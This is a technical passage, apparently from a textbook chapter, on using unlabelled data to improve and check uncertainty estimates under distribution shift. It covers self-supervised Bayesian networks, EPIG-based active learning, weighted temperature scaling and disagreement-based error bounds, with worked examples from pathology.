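Unlabelled inputs leave a conventional Bayesian neural network's posterior unchanged, so Sharma and colleagues invent a task that supplies its own labels. Their self-supervised BNN works as follows:

1. Draw M unlabelled images at random and number them from 1 to M.
2. Make two altered copies of each image by randomly cropping it, flipping it, changing its colours or turning it grey.
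3. Give both copies their image's number as a label.
4. Train an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of features, so that a simple classifier can tell from the features which image a copy came from.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 with new images and new copies at every training step, then freeze the encoder.
6. Train a linear layer on the real labels, using the encoder's features, and fit a last-layer Laplace approximation to its weights.

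The classifier in step 4 is temporary, and its weights come from the features themselves. If z_i and z_i′ are the features of the two copies of image i, scaled to length 1, its weights for number i follow a Gaussian distribution with mean

(z_i + z_i′) / (2τ)

Training adjusts τ and the variance along with the encoder. A copy's score for number i is the dot product of its features and these weights, and a softmax function turns the M scores into probabilities. Suppose there are 1,000 images, τ is 0.1 and the variance is negligible. If the two copies of an image have identical features, at right angles to those of every other image, the correct number scores 10 and the others score 0, which gives the correct number a probability of e¹⁰/(e¹⁰ + 999) = 0.96. If the encoder gave every image the same features, each number would have a probability of only 0.001. Training therefore makes the features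 of an image's copies more similar and those of different images less similar, which works against feature collapse.

The task also pushes apart images of the same class. If ten classes are equally common, about 100 of the 1,000 images belong to each class, and the task treats those 100 as different from one another.

The added assumption is that the alterations in step 2 do not change the true label, which cannot be confirmed from unlabelled images. In pathology, random colour changes would train the encoder to ignore differences in stain, which should help at the second hospital unless colour also distinguishes tumour from normal tissue. Sharma and colleagues recommend the method only where suitable alterations are known, as they are for ordinary photographs.

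### A prior under which similar images share a label

Once the encoder is frozen, only the last layer's weights are random. Take two classes and let φ(x) be the features of image x, scaled to length 1. The score is w · φ(x), where the prior for w is a Gaussian centred on zero with equal, independent variances. Across draws of w, the scores of two images have correlation

r = φ(x) · φ(x′)

If the sign of the score decides the class, the two images share a label with probability

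1 − arccos(r)/π

This is 0.5 when r is 0, and 0.86 when r is 0.9. Before training on any labels, the model therefore assigns a higher probability of sharing a label to images with similar features. The unlabelled images affect this probability by determining which images have similar features.

Sharma and colleagues tested the prior on three pairs of CIFAR-10 images: an image and its altered copy, two images of the same class, and two images of different classes. A good prior should give the first pair the highest probability of sharing a label and the third pair the lowest. The score is the proportion of random trials in which the prior orders all three correctly. A conventional BNN with Gaussian weights scored 0.261, and the self-supervised BNN scored 0.680. Ordering the pairs at random would give 0.167.

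They designed this score to measure what the training encourages, so they treat it only as confirmation that the method works as intended. Still, a prior that always identified altered copies but ordered the other two pairs at random would score only 0.5. A score of 0.680 means the prior placed the same-class pair above the different-class pair at least 68% of the time, although the encoder was trained without class labels.

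### Comparison with a deep ensemble

Sharma and colleagues used all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images as unlabelled data and gave each method between 50 and 50,000 of the labels. The table compares one self-supervised BNN with an ensemble of five networks. In the joint version, the encoder trains on the artificial task and the real labels together.

| Labels | NLL, ensemble | NLL, self-supervised | NLL, joint version | Accuracy, ensemble | Accuracy, self-supervised | ECE, ensemble | ECE, self-supervised |
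|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.689 | 1.047 | 0.996 | 19.0% | 66.3% | 0.353 | 0.017 |
| 500 | 1.805 | 0.454 | 0.441 | 39.2% | 84.8% | 0.106 | 0.015 |
| 5,000 | 0.846 | 0.361 | 0.369 | 72.1% | 87.7% | 0.038 | 0.011 |
| 50,000 | 0.272 | 0.325 | 0.256 | 91.8% | 88.6% | 0.037 | 0.008 |

With few labels, the self-supervised BNN does much better than the ensemble. With 50 labels, the ensemble's NLL is worse than 2.303, the value for giving every class the same probability. With all 50,000 labels, though, the ensemble beats the BNN. The frozen encoder probably limits the BNN, because accuracy rose by less than one point between 5,000 and 50,000 labels, while training the encoder jointly on the labels raised it to 91.7%. An ensemble of jointly trained networks did best, with an NLL of 0.204, so pretraining and ensembling are complementary.

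Much of the gain in NLL comes from accuracy. With 50 labels, the ensemble was right 19% of the time. A classifier with the same accuracy that always gave its top class a probability of 0.19 and split the rest evenly would be calibrated, but its NLL would still be about 2.27. By this rough estimate, perfect calibration would have closed only about half of the gap between 3.689 and 1.047. With 50,000 labels, the self-supervised BNN was better calibrated, but the ensemble had the better NLL because it was more accurate.

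The results also suggest that the unlabelled images mainly improved accuracy, while the last-layer Laplace approximation mainly improved calibration. Sharma and colleagues fitted this approximation to an ordinary network trained on 50 labels. It reduced the ECE from 0.659 to 0.027, but accuracy was still only 14.9%, barely better than guessing among ten classes. When they kept a pretrained encoder and removed the Laplace approximation, accuracy stayed high with few labels but calibration was worse.

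This compares training procedures, so it does not show that one Bayesian network estimates uncertainty better than five ordinary ones. The ensemble's members were trained from scratch on the labelled images, and pretraining could have improved them too. Every method also used a validation set of 1,000 labelled images, for example to decide when to stop training or how wide to make the prior. The smallest training set had only 50 labelled images, so someone with no other labels could not reproduce those results.

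On CIFAR-100, 50 labels leave at least half the classes without an example. With that few labels, the self-supervised BNN had a negative log-likelihood (NLL, lower is better) of 4.505, barely better than the 4.605 obtained by giving every class equal probability. With 50,000 labels, the deep ensemble had an NLL of 1.088, better than both versions of the self-supervised BNN, although an ensemble of the joint version reached 0.929.

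### Images unlike the training data

The results on severely distorted CIFAR-10 images were similar. The self-supervised BNN had a better NLL than the ensemble with up to 5,000 labels. With 50,000, the ensemble had the better NLL, at 0.984 against 1.287, and was also better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.060 against 0.091. The ensemble of jointly trained self-supervised networks came closer, with an NLL of 1.048, but was still worse. For detecting house numbers, the self-supervised BNN had an AUROC of 0.871 with 50 labels, while the ensemble was close to chance at 0.536. With 50,000 labels, the ensemble was slightly ahead, at 0.968 against 0.956.

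The unlabelled images in these tests were undistorted source images. Pretraining on unlabelled distorted images would have been closer to the second hospital's situation, but the results do not show how much it would help.

Pretraining also leaves uncertainty about the encoder unmeasured. One set of unlabelled images can generate any number of artificial tasks, and Sharma and colleagues note that with infinitely many, the posterior for the encoder's weights would shrink to a single setting. They use this to justify learning just one encoder. But the apparent certainty would come from repeating the artificial task, and would not show whether the features suit the real task.

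### Pulling unlabelled inputs towards labelled ones

Semi-supervised deep kernel learning (SSDKL) also learns features from unlabelled inputs, but it does so by reducing the uncertainty there. Jean, Xie and Ermon (2018), in *Semi-supervised Deep Kernel Learning*, designed it for predicting numbers. A network turns each input into features, and a Gaussian process makes predictions from them. With n labelled and m unlabelled inputs, training minimises

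(1/n) · NLL of the labels + (α/m) · Σ variance at unlabelled inputs

where α sets the strength of the second term. Transductive dropout pushes the variance at target inputs up, whereas SSDKL pushes it down at every unlabelled input.

An example with one labelled input shows how the features change. Suppose the Gaussian process has a prior variance of 1 and a covariance of e^(−d²/2) between two inputs whose features are a distance d apart. After one label without noise, the variance at distance d is

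1 − e^(−d²)

At a distance of 2, the variance is 0.98, but it falls to 0.22 if the network moves the unlabelled input to 0.5. Training can therefore reduce the penalty by giving unlabelled inputs the features of labelled ones. This helps if the inputs really are alike, which Jean and colleagues present as an assumption about the structure of the features. Otherwise, the penalty encourages feature collapse.

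Jean and colleagues prove that their objective is a form of posterior regularisation, in which the designer adds a requirement to the posterior instead of expressing it through the prior. Here, the requirement is low variance at unlabelled inputs.

On eight regression datasets, SSDKL reduced the RMSE by a median of 4.2% with 100 labels and 5.8% with 300, compared with the same model trained without unlabelled inputs. It increased the error on three datasets with 100 labels, by 22% on one of them, and on one dataset with 300.

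In a second test, SSDKL predicted local poverty in five African countries from satellite images, using features from an existing network and 300 labelled images. Its median error was 15.5% below that of an earlier method, compared with 13.8% for the version without unlabelled images. Adding each village's coordinates increased SSDKL's improvement to 17.9%, a slightly larger gain than the unlabelled images had provided.

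Both tests measured only prediction error, using RMSE. Because SSDKL deliberately reduces variance, it also needs a test of whether the remaining variance matches its errors. The results are therefore evidence that unlabelled inputs can improve features for regression, but weak evidence about uncertainty.

### Choosing which inputs to label

A hospital that can afford only a few labels has to choose which patches the pathologist will label. Active learning is the study of how to make this choice. The model scores every input in an unlabelled pool, a person labels the one with the highest score, and the model trains again. This repeats until the budget runs out.

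A standard score is Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD). It is the mutual information between label and weights that measures disagreement throughout this subject:

BALD(x) = I(y; w | x, D)

It tells how much the label of x should reduce uncertainty about the weights. Some weights have little influence on the predictions that matter, however, and Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, propose the expected predictive information gain (EPIG) instead. If x\* is a random input from the target distribution and y\* is its unknown label, then

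EPIG(x) = average over x\* of I(y; y\* | x, x\*, D)

EPIG measures how much labelling a candidate input x is expected to reduce the entropy of the prediction at a target input. Only the candidates need labels, so EPIG can be calculated with unlabelled target inputs. According to *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021), David MacKay introduced the idea in 1992 as the mean marginal information gain.

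A linear model with two weights shows the difference. Let y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + noise, where both weights have a prior variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 1. The only target input is (1, 0), so w₂ has no effect on the prediction there. In this model

BALD(x) = ½ ln(1 + x₁² + x₂²)

EPIG(x) = −½ ln(1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the candidate's label and the target's.

| Candidate input | BALD (nats) | EPIG (nats) |
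|---|---|---|
| (0, 10) | 2.31 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| (10, 0) | 2.31 | 0.34 |

BALD prefers (0, 10) to (1, 0), although labelling (0, 10) would give information only about w₂ and would not change the uncertainty in the target prediction. EPIG can favour inputs far from the target, such as the third candidate, (10, 0). Its label depends on w₁ but not w₂, and the noise matters less because the input is large.

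In classification, EPIG needs only several networks' predictions for the candidate and the target. The networks' errors are independent once the weights are known, so the joint probability of the two labels is an average of products over K networks:

p(y, y\* | x, x\*) ≈ (1/K) Σ_k p(y | x, w_k) · p(y\* | x\*, w_k)

Suppose one network gives both the candidate patch and the target patch a 0.9 probability of tumour, and another gives both 0.1. Their average prediction for the target is 0.5. If the pathologist finds that the candidate is a tumour, the first network becomes more credible and the target's probability rises to 0.82. If the candidate is normal, the target's probability falls to 0.18. The EPIG score is 0.22 nats and the BALD score is 0.37 nats. If both networks instead gave the target 0.9, no label for the candidate could change that prediction, so EPIG would be zero while BALD stayed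 at 0.37.

EPIG can never exceed BALD. Bickford Smith, Foster and Rainforth (2024), in *Making Better Use of Unlabelled Data in Bayesian Active Learning*, prove this by splitting BALD into two parts:

BALD(x) = EPIG(x) + average over x\* of I(y; w | x, x\*, y\*, D)

The second part is the information the candidate's label would still add about the weights if the target's label were already known. It cannot be negative. For the candidate (0, 10), it is the whole 2.31 nats.

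### When information about the weights is wasted

The irrelevant part of the information that BALD measures has no upper limit. In 2023, Bickford Smith and colleagues gave an example with a Gaussian process that only has to make predictions for inputs between 0 and 1. Suppose we label M inputs, at M, 2M, 3M and so on. When M is large, the inputs are nearly independent, and each label adds about 0.35 nats of information about the function. As M grows, BALD therefore goes to infinity, while the information about the predictions between 0 and 1 goes to zero.

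This problem matters more in practice with large pools because they contain more unusual inputs. In a simulated task with two input values and a pool of 100,000, choosing by BALD gave much lower accuracy than choosing at random, since BALD kept selecting extreme points. EPIG did better than both. In pathology, the equivalent of an extreme point might be a patch with a fold in the tissue or a pen mark on the glass. Networks may disagree strongly about such a patch, but labelling it would help with few others.

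The same 2023 paper tested dropout networks on three versions of MNIST. The first had balanced classes, the second had a pool in which five digits were ten times as common as the other five, and the third required only telling 1s from 7s, although the pool contained all ten digits. Choosing data with EPIG gave higher accuracy than BALD or random choice on all three, with the largest advantage over BALD on the third. EPIG still did well when Bickford Smith and colleagues used the pool in place of real target inputs, so exact knowledge of the target distribution was not essential in these tests.

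The pool and the target inputs can also come from different places. If privacy rules prevented labelling of the second hospital's slides, EPIG could use them as target inputs and select patches from the first hospital to label. The scores would be only as good as the networks' estimates of which patches are informative about each other. If a new stain led all the networks to make the same wrong predictions on the target patches, EPIG would be close to zero for every candidate.

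For classification, EPIG takes more computation than BALD because the work per candidate grows with K × T instead of K, where K is the number of networks and T is the number of target inputs. But EPIG doesn't require retraining for each possible label, unlike older methods that estimate how much each candidate would reduce the error.

### Active learning with a pretrained encoder

EPIG relies on the model to identify which inputs are related, which a network trained from scratch on a few labels does poorly. Such a network also uses labels to learn features it could have learned from unlabelled images. Bickford Smith, Foster and Rainforth therefore pretrain an encoder on unlabelled images, freeze it, and use active learning only to train a small prediction head on top. The head must give varied predictions for each input, so they use either a random forest, whose trees serve as the ensemble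 members, or a small network with dropout.

They have another reason for freezing the encoder. BALD and EPIG calculate how much uncertainty would fall if the model learned from the new label by an exact Bayesian update. Retraining a whole network is very different from such an update, so the actual change may bear little relation to the calculated one. The mismatch is likely to be smaller when only a small head is trained. Using a small head may also help separate the two kinds of uncertainty, which standard methods do inconsistently in a test described in a later section.

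The main experiments started with two labels per class, added labels up to a total of 300, and were repeated 20 times. On MNIST, dSprites (simple drawn shapes) and CIFAR-10, models with pretrained encoders were more accurate than those trained from scratch. With a pretrained encoder, EPIG reliably beat random choice but BALD did not. When Bickford Smith and colleagues tried four combinations of encoder and head on MNIST, BALD clearly beat random choice in only two, while EPIG's advantage was fairly stable.

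These results may explain some contradictory earlier findings. The paper cites four image-classification studies in which no selection method reliably beat random choice once the model used unlabelled data. Bickford Smith and colleagues attribute this partly to the use of BALD and partly to carefully curated pools, in which a random image is a good one to label. Consistent with the second explanation, both BALD and EPIG beat random choice by much more when the task was to tell cats from dogs and the pool contained all ten CIFAR-10 classes.

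The largest test used ImageNet and allowed 1,000 labels. The task was to sort photographs into ten main groups, such as birds, boats and fungi, or an eleventh called "other". Of the original 1,000 classes, 747 belonged to "other". The pool contained the same number of images from each class, so about three-quarters of the images labelled under random choice came from "other". The test images came mostly from the ten main groups. Choosing images with EPIG gave higher accuracy than BALD, random choice and six other methods, including some that choose images to cover the whole pool evenly.

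Part of that advantage may come from EPIG's use of unlabelled images representative of the test data, which the other methods did not use. These images showed that the main groups mattered most. BALD also shifted its labels towards those groups without the images, but EPIG's lead still reflects both a better score and more information about the target. A hospital with unlabelled target slides would have that information too, so the comparison is fair for that setting.

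Pretraining also shortens each round. On CIFAR-10, choosing an image with EPIG and updating the model took 29 seconds with a pretrained encoder and 42 minutes without one. These times exclude pretraining, which happens once. A half-minute wait is short enough for a pathologist to label patches in one sitting.

Although the experiments measured only accuracy, and so do not show that EPIG leads to better calibrated predictions, they show that a small head on pretrained features can estimate epistemic uncertainty well enough to guide labelling. Sharma and colleagues found something similar on CIFAR-10, increasing the number of labels from 50 to 500, ten at a time. Their self-supervised BNN was far more accurate than a deep ensemble when both used BALD to choose which images to label. But a pretrained network with an ordinary last layer, using entropy to choose, came close to the BNN, so most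 of the benefit there came from the features.

### Larger pretrained models

Many users now start from a large encoder trained by someone else. It is still unclear how much a Bayesian last layer adds to features of that quality. *Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate* (2026) compares three kinds of last layer on frozen features from DINOv3, a family of large image encoders. The five tasks have between about 1,000 and 75,800 training images and between 37 and 196 classes. The first kind is an ordinary linear layer with temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by a number fitted on held-out labels. The second is a variational last layer, which learns a Gaussian distribution over the weights by gradient descent. The third, the paper's own method, also keeps a distribution over the weights but updates it batch by batch with a filtering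 rule.

The table gives the results for the largest encoder on the task with the most classes, recognising models of car.

| Last layer | Accuracy | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, with temperature scaling | 88.4% | 0.372 |
| Variational | 88.2% | 0.388 |
| Filtered | 92.9% | 0.257 |

The variational layer did slightly worse than the linear layer with one fitted number, and the paper concludes that such layers generally improve little on it. The filtered layer had the best accuracy and NLL on all five tasks. On cars, though, its accuracy was 4.5 points higher, so at least part of its better NLL comes from better classification. A linear layer with temperature scaling has no samples whose predictions could differ, so it can't be used to compute BALD or EPIG, even where it matches a Bayesian layer on accuracy and NLL.

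The result is compatible with the large improvement that Sharma and colleagues found from the Laplace approximation. Their pretrained baseline had no temperature scaling, and their clearest gains came with 50 or 500 labels, fewer than any of the DINOv3 tasks had. A Bayesian last layer should matter most when labels are scarce, because the weights are most uncertain then.

The choice of encoder may also matter. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compares 16 frozen encoders for satellite and aerial images, including on shifted data and with different amounts of training data. Every encoder gets the same kind of last layer, which is never tuned for calibration, so differences in calibration should come from the encoders. The paper also warns that any calibration figure depends on the last layer. A hospital therefore cannot rely on an encoder's published figure if it plans to attach a different classifier.

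Some pretrained models can supply EPIG without any distribution over weights. A tabular foundation model is a network, pretrained on many tables, that takes a set of labelled rows as part of its input and predicts the label of a new row without further training. *When, Where, How* (2026) uses such a model to calculate a version of EPIG called EPIC:

1. Ask the model for the probability of each possible label of the candidate row.
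2. Add the candidate to the labelled rows with one of those labels, and record the prediction for a target row. Repeat for every other label.
3. Average these predictions, weighting each by the probability of the label that produced it.
4. Subtract the weighted average of their entropies from the entropy of the averaged prediction. Then average the result over the target rows.

In the example with two patches, the model would return 0.82 and 0.18 directly in step 2, and EPIC would still be 0.22 nats. The score is zero only if no label of the candidate would change the prediction for any target row. Because the model's weights never change, the update used to calculate the score is exactly the one that happens when the real label arrives. This removes the mismatch that led Bickford Smith and colleagues to freeze their encoder. The pretrained model could still respond wrongly to new labels,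 and EPIC would then choose the wrong rows.

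## Checking and recalibrating a trained model

A hospital that buys a finished classifier usually can't retrain it, but the hospital can use its unlabelled slides to adjust the classifier's probabilities or estimate how often the classifier will be wrong.

### Temperature scaling and its limits

The standard adjustment after training is temperature scaling. It divides the scores z(x) of all the classes by one number τ, the temperature, before the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

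p(y = k | x) = softmax_k( z(x) / τ )

The usual choice of τ minimises negative log-likelihood on labelled examples held out from training. Fitting this single number takes few labels. In a two-class problem, a score of 4 for tumour gives a probability of 0.98 at τ = 1 and 0.88 at τ = 2. Changing τ never changes the top class, so accuracy stays the same.

But those labels come from the source, so τ makes confidence match accuracy only there. Sagawa and colleagues' standard network correctly classified 90.6% of patches from the training hospitals and 82.0% from the new hospital. If its average confidence after temperature scaling were 0.906 on both sets of patches, its expected calibration error (ECE) at the new hospital would be at least 0.086.

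Temperature scaling can also make calibration worse. Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, trained a network to recognise office objects in photographs from a DSLR camera and tested it on pictures from Amazon. It got 70% of these wrong, with an ECE of 0.351. Fitting a temperature to DSLR photographs raised the ECE to 0.662. All of the calibration error was overconfidence, so average confidence must have risen from 65% to 96%. The network probably classified nearly all of the 74 validation photographs correctly, in which case fitting the temperature to them would have made it more confident.

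### Weighting the labelled examples

Unlabelled target inputs can correct τ if the shift is a covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but each input keeps the same label probabilities. If source inputs have density p(x) and target inputs have density p′(x), then

E_target[loss] = E_source[ w(x) · loss ], with w(x) = p′(x) / p(x)

Computing the right-hand side requires labels only from the source. It also requires p(x) to be above zero wherever p′(x) is, because no weight can compensate for a kind of patch that the source lacks.

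Nobody has to estimate the two densities separately. One can train a second classifier, the discriminator, to tell source inputs from target inputs, using equal numbers of each. If g(x) is the probability it gives to "source", the ideal discriminator has

g(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + p′(x)), so w(x) = (1 − g(x)) / g(x)

A labelled patch with g = 0.2 counts four times, and one with g = 0.8 counts as a quarter of a patch.

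Suppose the validation set has 900 patches with a normal stain and 100 with a faint stain, and the network gets 95% of the normal patches and 70% of the faint ones right. Its overall accuracy is 92.5%. If half of the target patches are faint, the weights are 0.56 for normal patches and 5 for faint ones, and the weighted accuracy is 82.5%. A temperature fitted with these weights would lower the network's confidence to match this lower accuracy.

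Park and colleagues train the discriminator on the trained network's features and calibrate it with temperature scaling. They then choose the τ that minimises the weighted squared error on the labelled validation set. They justify this with an upper bound on the squared calibration error on the target:

E_source[ ‖f(x) − y‖² · (1/ĝ(x) − 1/2) ] + (1 + U)⁴ · (excess error of ĝ)

Here f(x) lists the predicted probabilities, y is the one-hot label, ĝ is the trained discriminator, and U is the largest possible weight. The excess error is how much ĝ's squared error exceeds the ideal discriminator's. The proof assumes that ‖f(x) − y‖² is at most 1, but it reaches 2 for a fully confident mistake. Correcting this only changes 1/ĝ − 1/2 to 1/ĝ.

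The bound shows what to minimise but is too loose to be a guarantee. If U is 10, then (1 + U)⁴ is 14,641, so an excess error of 0.001 adds 14.6 to the bound, although the squared calibration error cannot exceed 2.

### Why weights fail in high dimensions

Large weights are hard to avoid when inputs have many dimensions. Suppose an input has d independent values, each with a variance of 1, and each has a mean of 0 in the source and 0.2 in the target. The weight is then

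w(x) = exp(0.2 · Σx_i − 0.02d)

Unequal weights make an average noisier, as if it came from fewer examples. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw² ≈ n / E_source[w²] = n · e^(−0.04d)

The table gives its value for 10,000 labelled examples, along with the accuracy of the ideal discriminator.

| Dimensions | Discriminator accuracy | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
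| 1 | 54% | 9,608 |
| 10 | 62% | 6,703 |
| 100 | 84% | 183 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | Below 1 by the formula |

In 1,000 dimensions the formula gives 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ effective examples. The true value can't be below 1, so the approximation fails, and in practice a few examples carry almost all the weight. Matching the 183 effective examples in the third row would take about 4 × 10¹⁹ labelled examples. Each value shifts as little as before, but the thousand shifts together identify the source almost perfectly. Data from two hospitals that use different stains may differ in the same way.

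### What learned features assume

The relevant dimensions are those of the features the discriminator receives. If several inputs share the same features, their common weight is an average of their separate weights, so using features can only make the weights more equal. Park and colleagues go further and train an extra layer to produce features from which a discriminator cannot tell source from target, but a classifier can still recognise the source classes. They then retrain the discriminator on these features to compute the weights.

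This requires the stronger assumption that the label has the same probability given the features in both hospitals. Even if this is true of the full images, it may not be true of the features, which may have discarded the information that made it true. Suppose half of the source patches are tumours but only 10% of the target patches are, and the features have exactly the same distribution in both hospitals. Every weight is then 1, so a classifier that is perfect on the source makes no errors on the weighted validation set. But it will label half of the target patches as tumours, so it will be wrong on at least 40% of them.

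The next table gives ECE on the target for several of their tests. USPS, like MNIST, contains handwritten digits, and SVHN contains house numbers.

| Source and target | Error rate | No scaling | Source temperature | Weighted | Weighted, learned features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no shift | 0.9% | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| USPS to MNIST | 47.4% | 0.424 | 0.369 | 0.077 | 0.106 |
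| MNIST to USPS | 22.5% | 0.213 | 0.122 | 0.159 | 0.109 |
| SVHN to MNIST | 34.1% | 0.339 | 0.286 | 0.261 | 0.216 |
| MNIST to SVHN | 70.4% | 0.600 | 0.103 | 0.255 | 0.086 |
| DSLR to Amazon | 70.1% | 0.351 | 0.662 | 0.659 | 0.213 |

Using weights and learned features together beat the source temperature on all five shifts. Weighting alone helped greatly from USPS to MNIST, but it was worse than the source temperature on two shifts and made almost no difference from DSLR to Amazon. Weighting cannot reveal the mistakes a network makes elsewhere if it makes hardly any on the validation set. Learned features without weights reached 0.214 from DSLR to Amazon, so the features account for almost all of the improvement there.

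The results from MNIST to SVHN are less convincing than they look because the combined method's ECE had a standard deviation of 0.056 between runs, about three times its improvement over the source temperature. Park and colleagues attribute this variation to unstable weights, since very few of the handwritten digits resemble house numbers.

### Estimating the error rate from two networks

Before adjusting any probabilities, the hospital may want to know how often the classifier is wrong on its slides. *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) proposes estimating this by training two networks with the same design on the same data, with different random seeds, and counting how often they predict different classes for unlabelled inputs.

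This disagreement rate counts differences in the predicted class, whereas the mutual information used to measure disagreement elsewhere depends on the predicted probabilities. Two networks that give a patch tumour probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 disagree by this count, although their mutual information is only 0.0002 nats. If they instead give it 0.9 and 0.6, they agree by this count, but their mutual information rises to 0.063 nats.

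If both networks have an error rate of ε, their disagreement rate can range from 0, if they make identical mistakes, to 2ε, if they never get the same input wrong. In practice it was close to ε. Networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images had an average error rate of 33.7%, and pairs that differed only in their initial weights disagreed on 30.7% of test images.

Jiang and colleagues explain this through calibration. Imagine training a very large number of networks and letting each vote for a class. Take all the patches for which 80% of the networks vote "tumour". Two networks drawn at random disagree on such a patch with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. If the votes are calibrated, 80% of these patches really are tumours, and a random network is wrong with probability

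0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32

For any vote share q, the error rate and the disagreement rate both equal 2q(1 − q), so their averages over all patches are also equal. But if only 60% of the patches were tumours, the error rate would be 0.44 while the disagreement rate stayed at 0.32. If every network made the same mistake, the disagreement rate would be zero.

The votes therefore have to be calibrated on the target. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that this makes the argument circular, because checking calibration requires target labels, and anyone with those labels can measure the error rate directly. They tested 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and found that calibration got worse as disagreement increased. It was worse still on CINIC-10, which adds ImageNet pictures of the same classes. But the gap between error and disagreement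 levelled off as disagreement rose, so the two are more closely related than the calibration argument can explain.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if calibration holds, and their tests under distribution shift gave mixed results. They used photographs, artworks, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes, training on one style and testing on the others. With pretrained networks, error and disagreement were roughly equal except when the networks were trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, or trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

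### Agreement on a line

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, use many networks and don't require them to be calibrated. They start from an earlier finding that, for many shifts, networks' source and target accuracies lie close to a straight line after a transformation Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution:

Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b

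Finding a and b this way requires target labels. But when they plotted pairs of networks' agreement rates on the source against their agreement rates on the target, they got a line with nearly the same a and b. One can therefore fit the line to agreement rates, without target labels, and use it to predict a network's target accuracy from its measured source accuracy. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) adapts the procedure to large pretrained models.

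For satellite images, the agreement line had a = 0.954 and b = −0.121, and the accuracy line had a = 0.952 and b = −0.163. For a network with 60% source accuracy, the agreement line predicts 54.8% accuracy on the target, and the accuracy line predicts 53.1%. Baek and colleagues report an average error of at most two percentage points on datasets where agreement follows a line.

On Camelyon17, the pathology dataset, a straight line explained only 26% of the variation in accuracy and 23% of the variation in agreement, compared with 99.5% of the variation in agreement on the satellite images. The second hospital could detect the poor fit for agreement from its unlabelled slides, and so would know not to rely on the estimate. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) also notes that neither accuracy nor agreement follows a line under every shift.

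### The largest disagreement the data allow

The estimates above can be too optimistic, which is more dangerous for a clinic than being too pessimistic. In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) look for an upper limit on the error rate instead. For two classifiers h and c, the disagreement discrepancy Δ(h, c) is their disagreement rate on the target minus their rate on the source. If c were the true labelling, h's target error would be exactly its source error plus Δ(h, c).

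The true labelling is unknown, so they train a critic c to agree with h on source inputs and disagree with it on target inputs as much as possible. The critic is a linear classifier that receives either h's features or its output scores. With n labelled source examples and m unlabelled target inputs, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

target error ≤ source error + Δ(h, c) + √( (n + 4m) · ln(1/δ) / (2nm) )

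The key assumption is that h's discrepancy with the true labelling is no larger than its discrepancy with the critic. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that this is reasonable because the critic is trained to maximise that discrepancy, while the true labels are not chosen with h in mind.

Suppose h has a source error of 9.4%, and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of source patches and 25% of target patches. With 10,000 patches of each kind and δ = 0.01, the limit is 9.4% + 22% + 3.4% = 34.8%. With only 100 of each, the last term rises from 3.4% to 34%.

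Tests of the method covered 11 image datasets with many kinds of shift. The table compares it with two simpler estimates, both made after temperature scaling on the source data. Average confidence uses the network's mean confidence on the target data as an estimate of its accuracy there. Thresholded confidence sets a confidence threshold so that the share of source examples below it equals the source error rate, then uses the share of target inputs below that threshold as the estimated target error. An estimate is "safe" if the true error does not exceed it.

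| Method | Average distance from true error | Safe estimates | Safe estimates, aligned features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.106 | 12% | 2% |
| Thresholded confidence | 0.067 | 30% | 18% |
| Critic on features | 0.281 | 100% | 100% |
| Critic on output scores | 0.150 | 99% | 75% |
| Critic on output scores, no sampling term | 0.083 | 76% | 42% |

The critic's limits are nearly always safe but much less precise. A hospital deciding whether to use a classifier would probably prefer them, since the simpler methods underestimated the error on most shifts.

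The last column is for networks trained to make source and target features indistinguishable, as Park and colleagues do to control their weights. That training also weakens the check. A critic with discrepancy Δ can be used as a discriminator with accuracy (1 + Δ)/2, so if no discriminator is right more than 55% of the time, no critic has a discrepancy above 0.10. In the example where tumours fell from 50% to 10% of patches, every critic on the aligned features would have zero discrepancy, although the error rate was at least 40%.

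The limit can also fail if training does not find a good enough critic. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) warns that underestimating the largest discrepancy makes the limit look deceptively tight. Rosenfeld and Garg found that the penalty from *Agree to Disagree* produced weaker critics than a loss they designed for the purpose.

### An average over patches or one patch

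None of these error estimates shows which patches the classifier gets wrong, and neither does temperature scaling. With two classes, dividing every score by the same positive number leaves the patches in the same order of confidence. However well the weights reflect the target, a pathologist who checks the 1,000 least confident patches will check the same 1,000 before and after scaling, and the AUROC for detecting errors does not change. With more classes the order can change, but τ still contains no information about any particular input.

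Suppose the network in the two-stain example gives every patch the same confidence. Weighted scaling would set that confidence to 0.825, which is calibrated on average over the target but 0.125 too low for patches with a normal stain and 0.125 too high for faint ones. The pathologist needs an uncertainty estimate that differs between the two kinds of patch.

Disagreement rates can also match the error rate on average but not for individual patches. Where 80% of networks vote "tumour", the disagreement rate is 0.32 for every patch, but the error rate is 0.2 for tumour patches and 0.8 for the rest. Kirsch and Gal add that the disagreement rate reflects total uncertainty, so it cannot show how much of the error more labels would remove.

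### Language models without labelled questions

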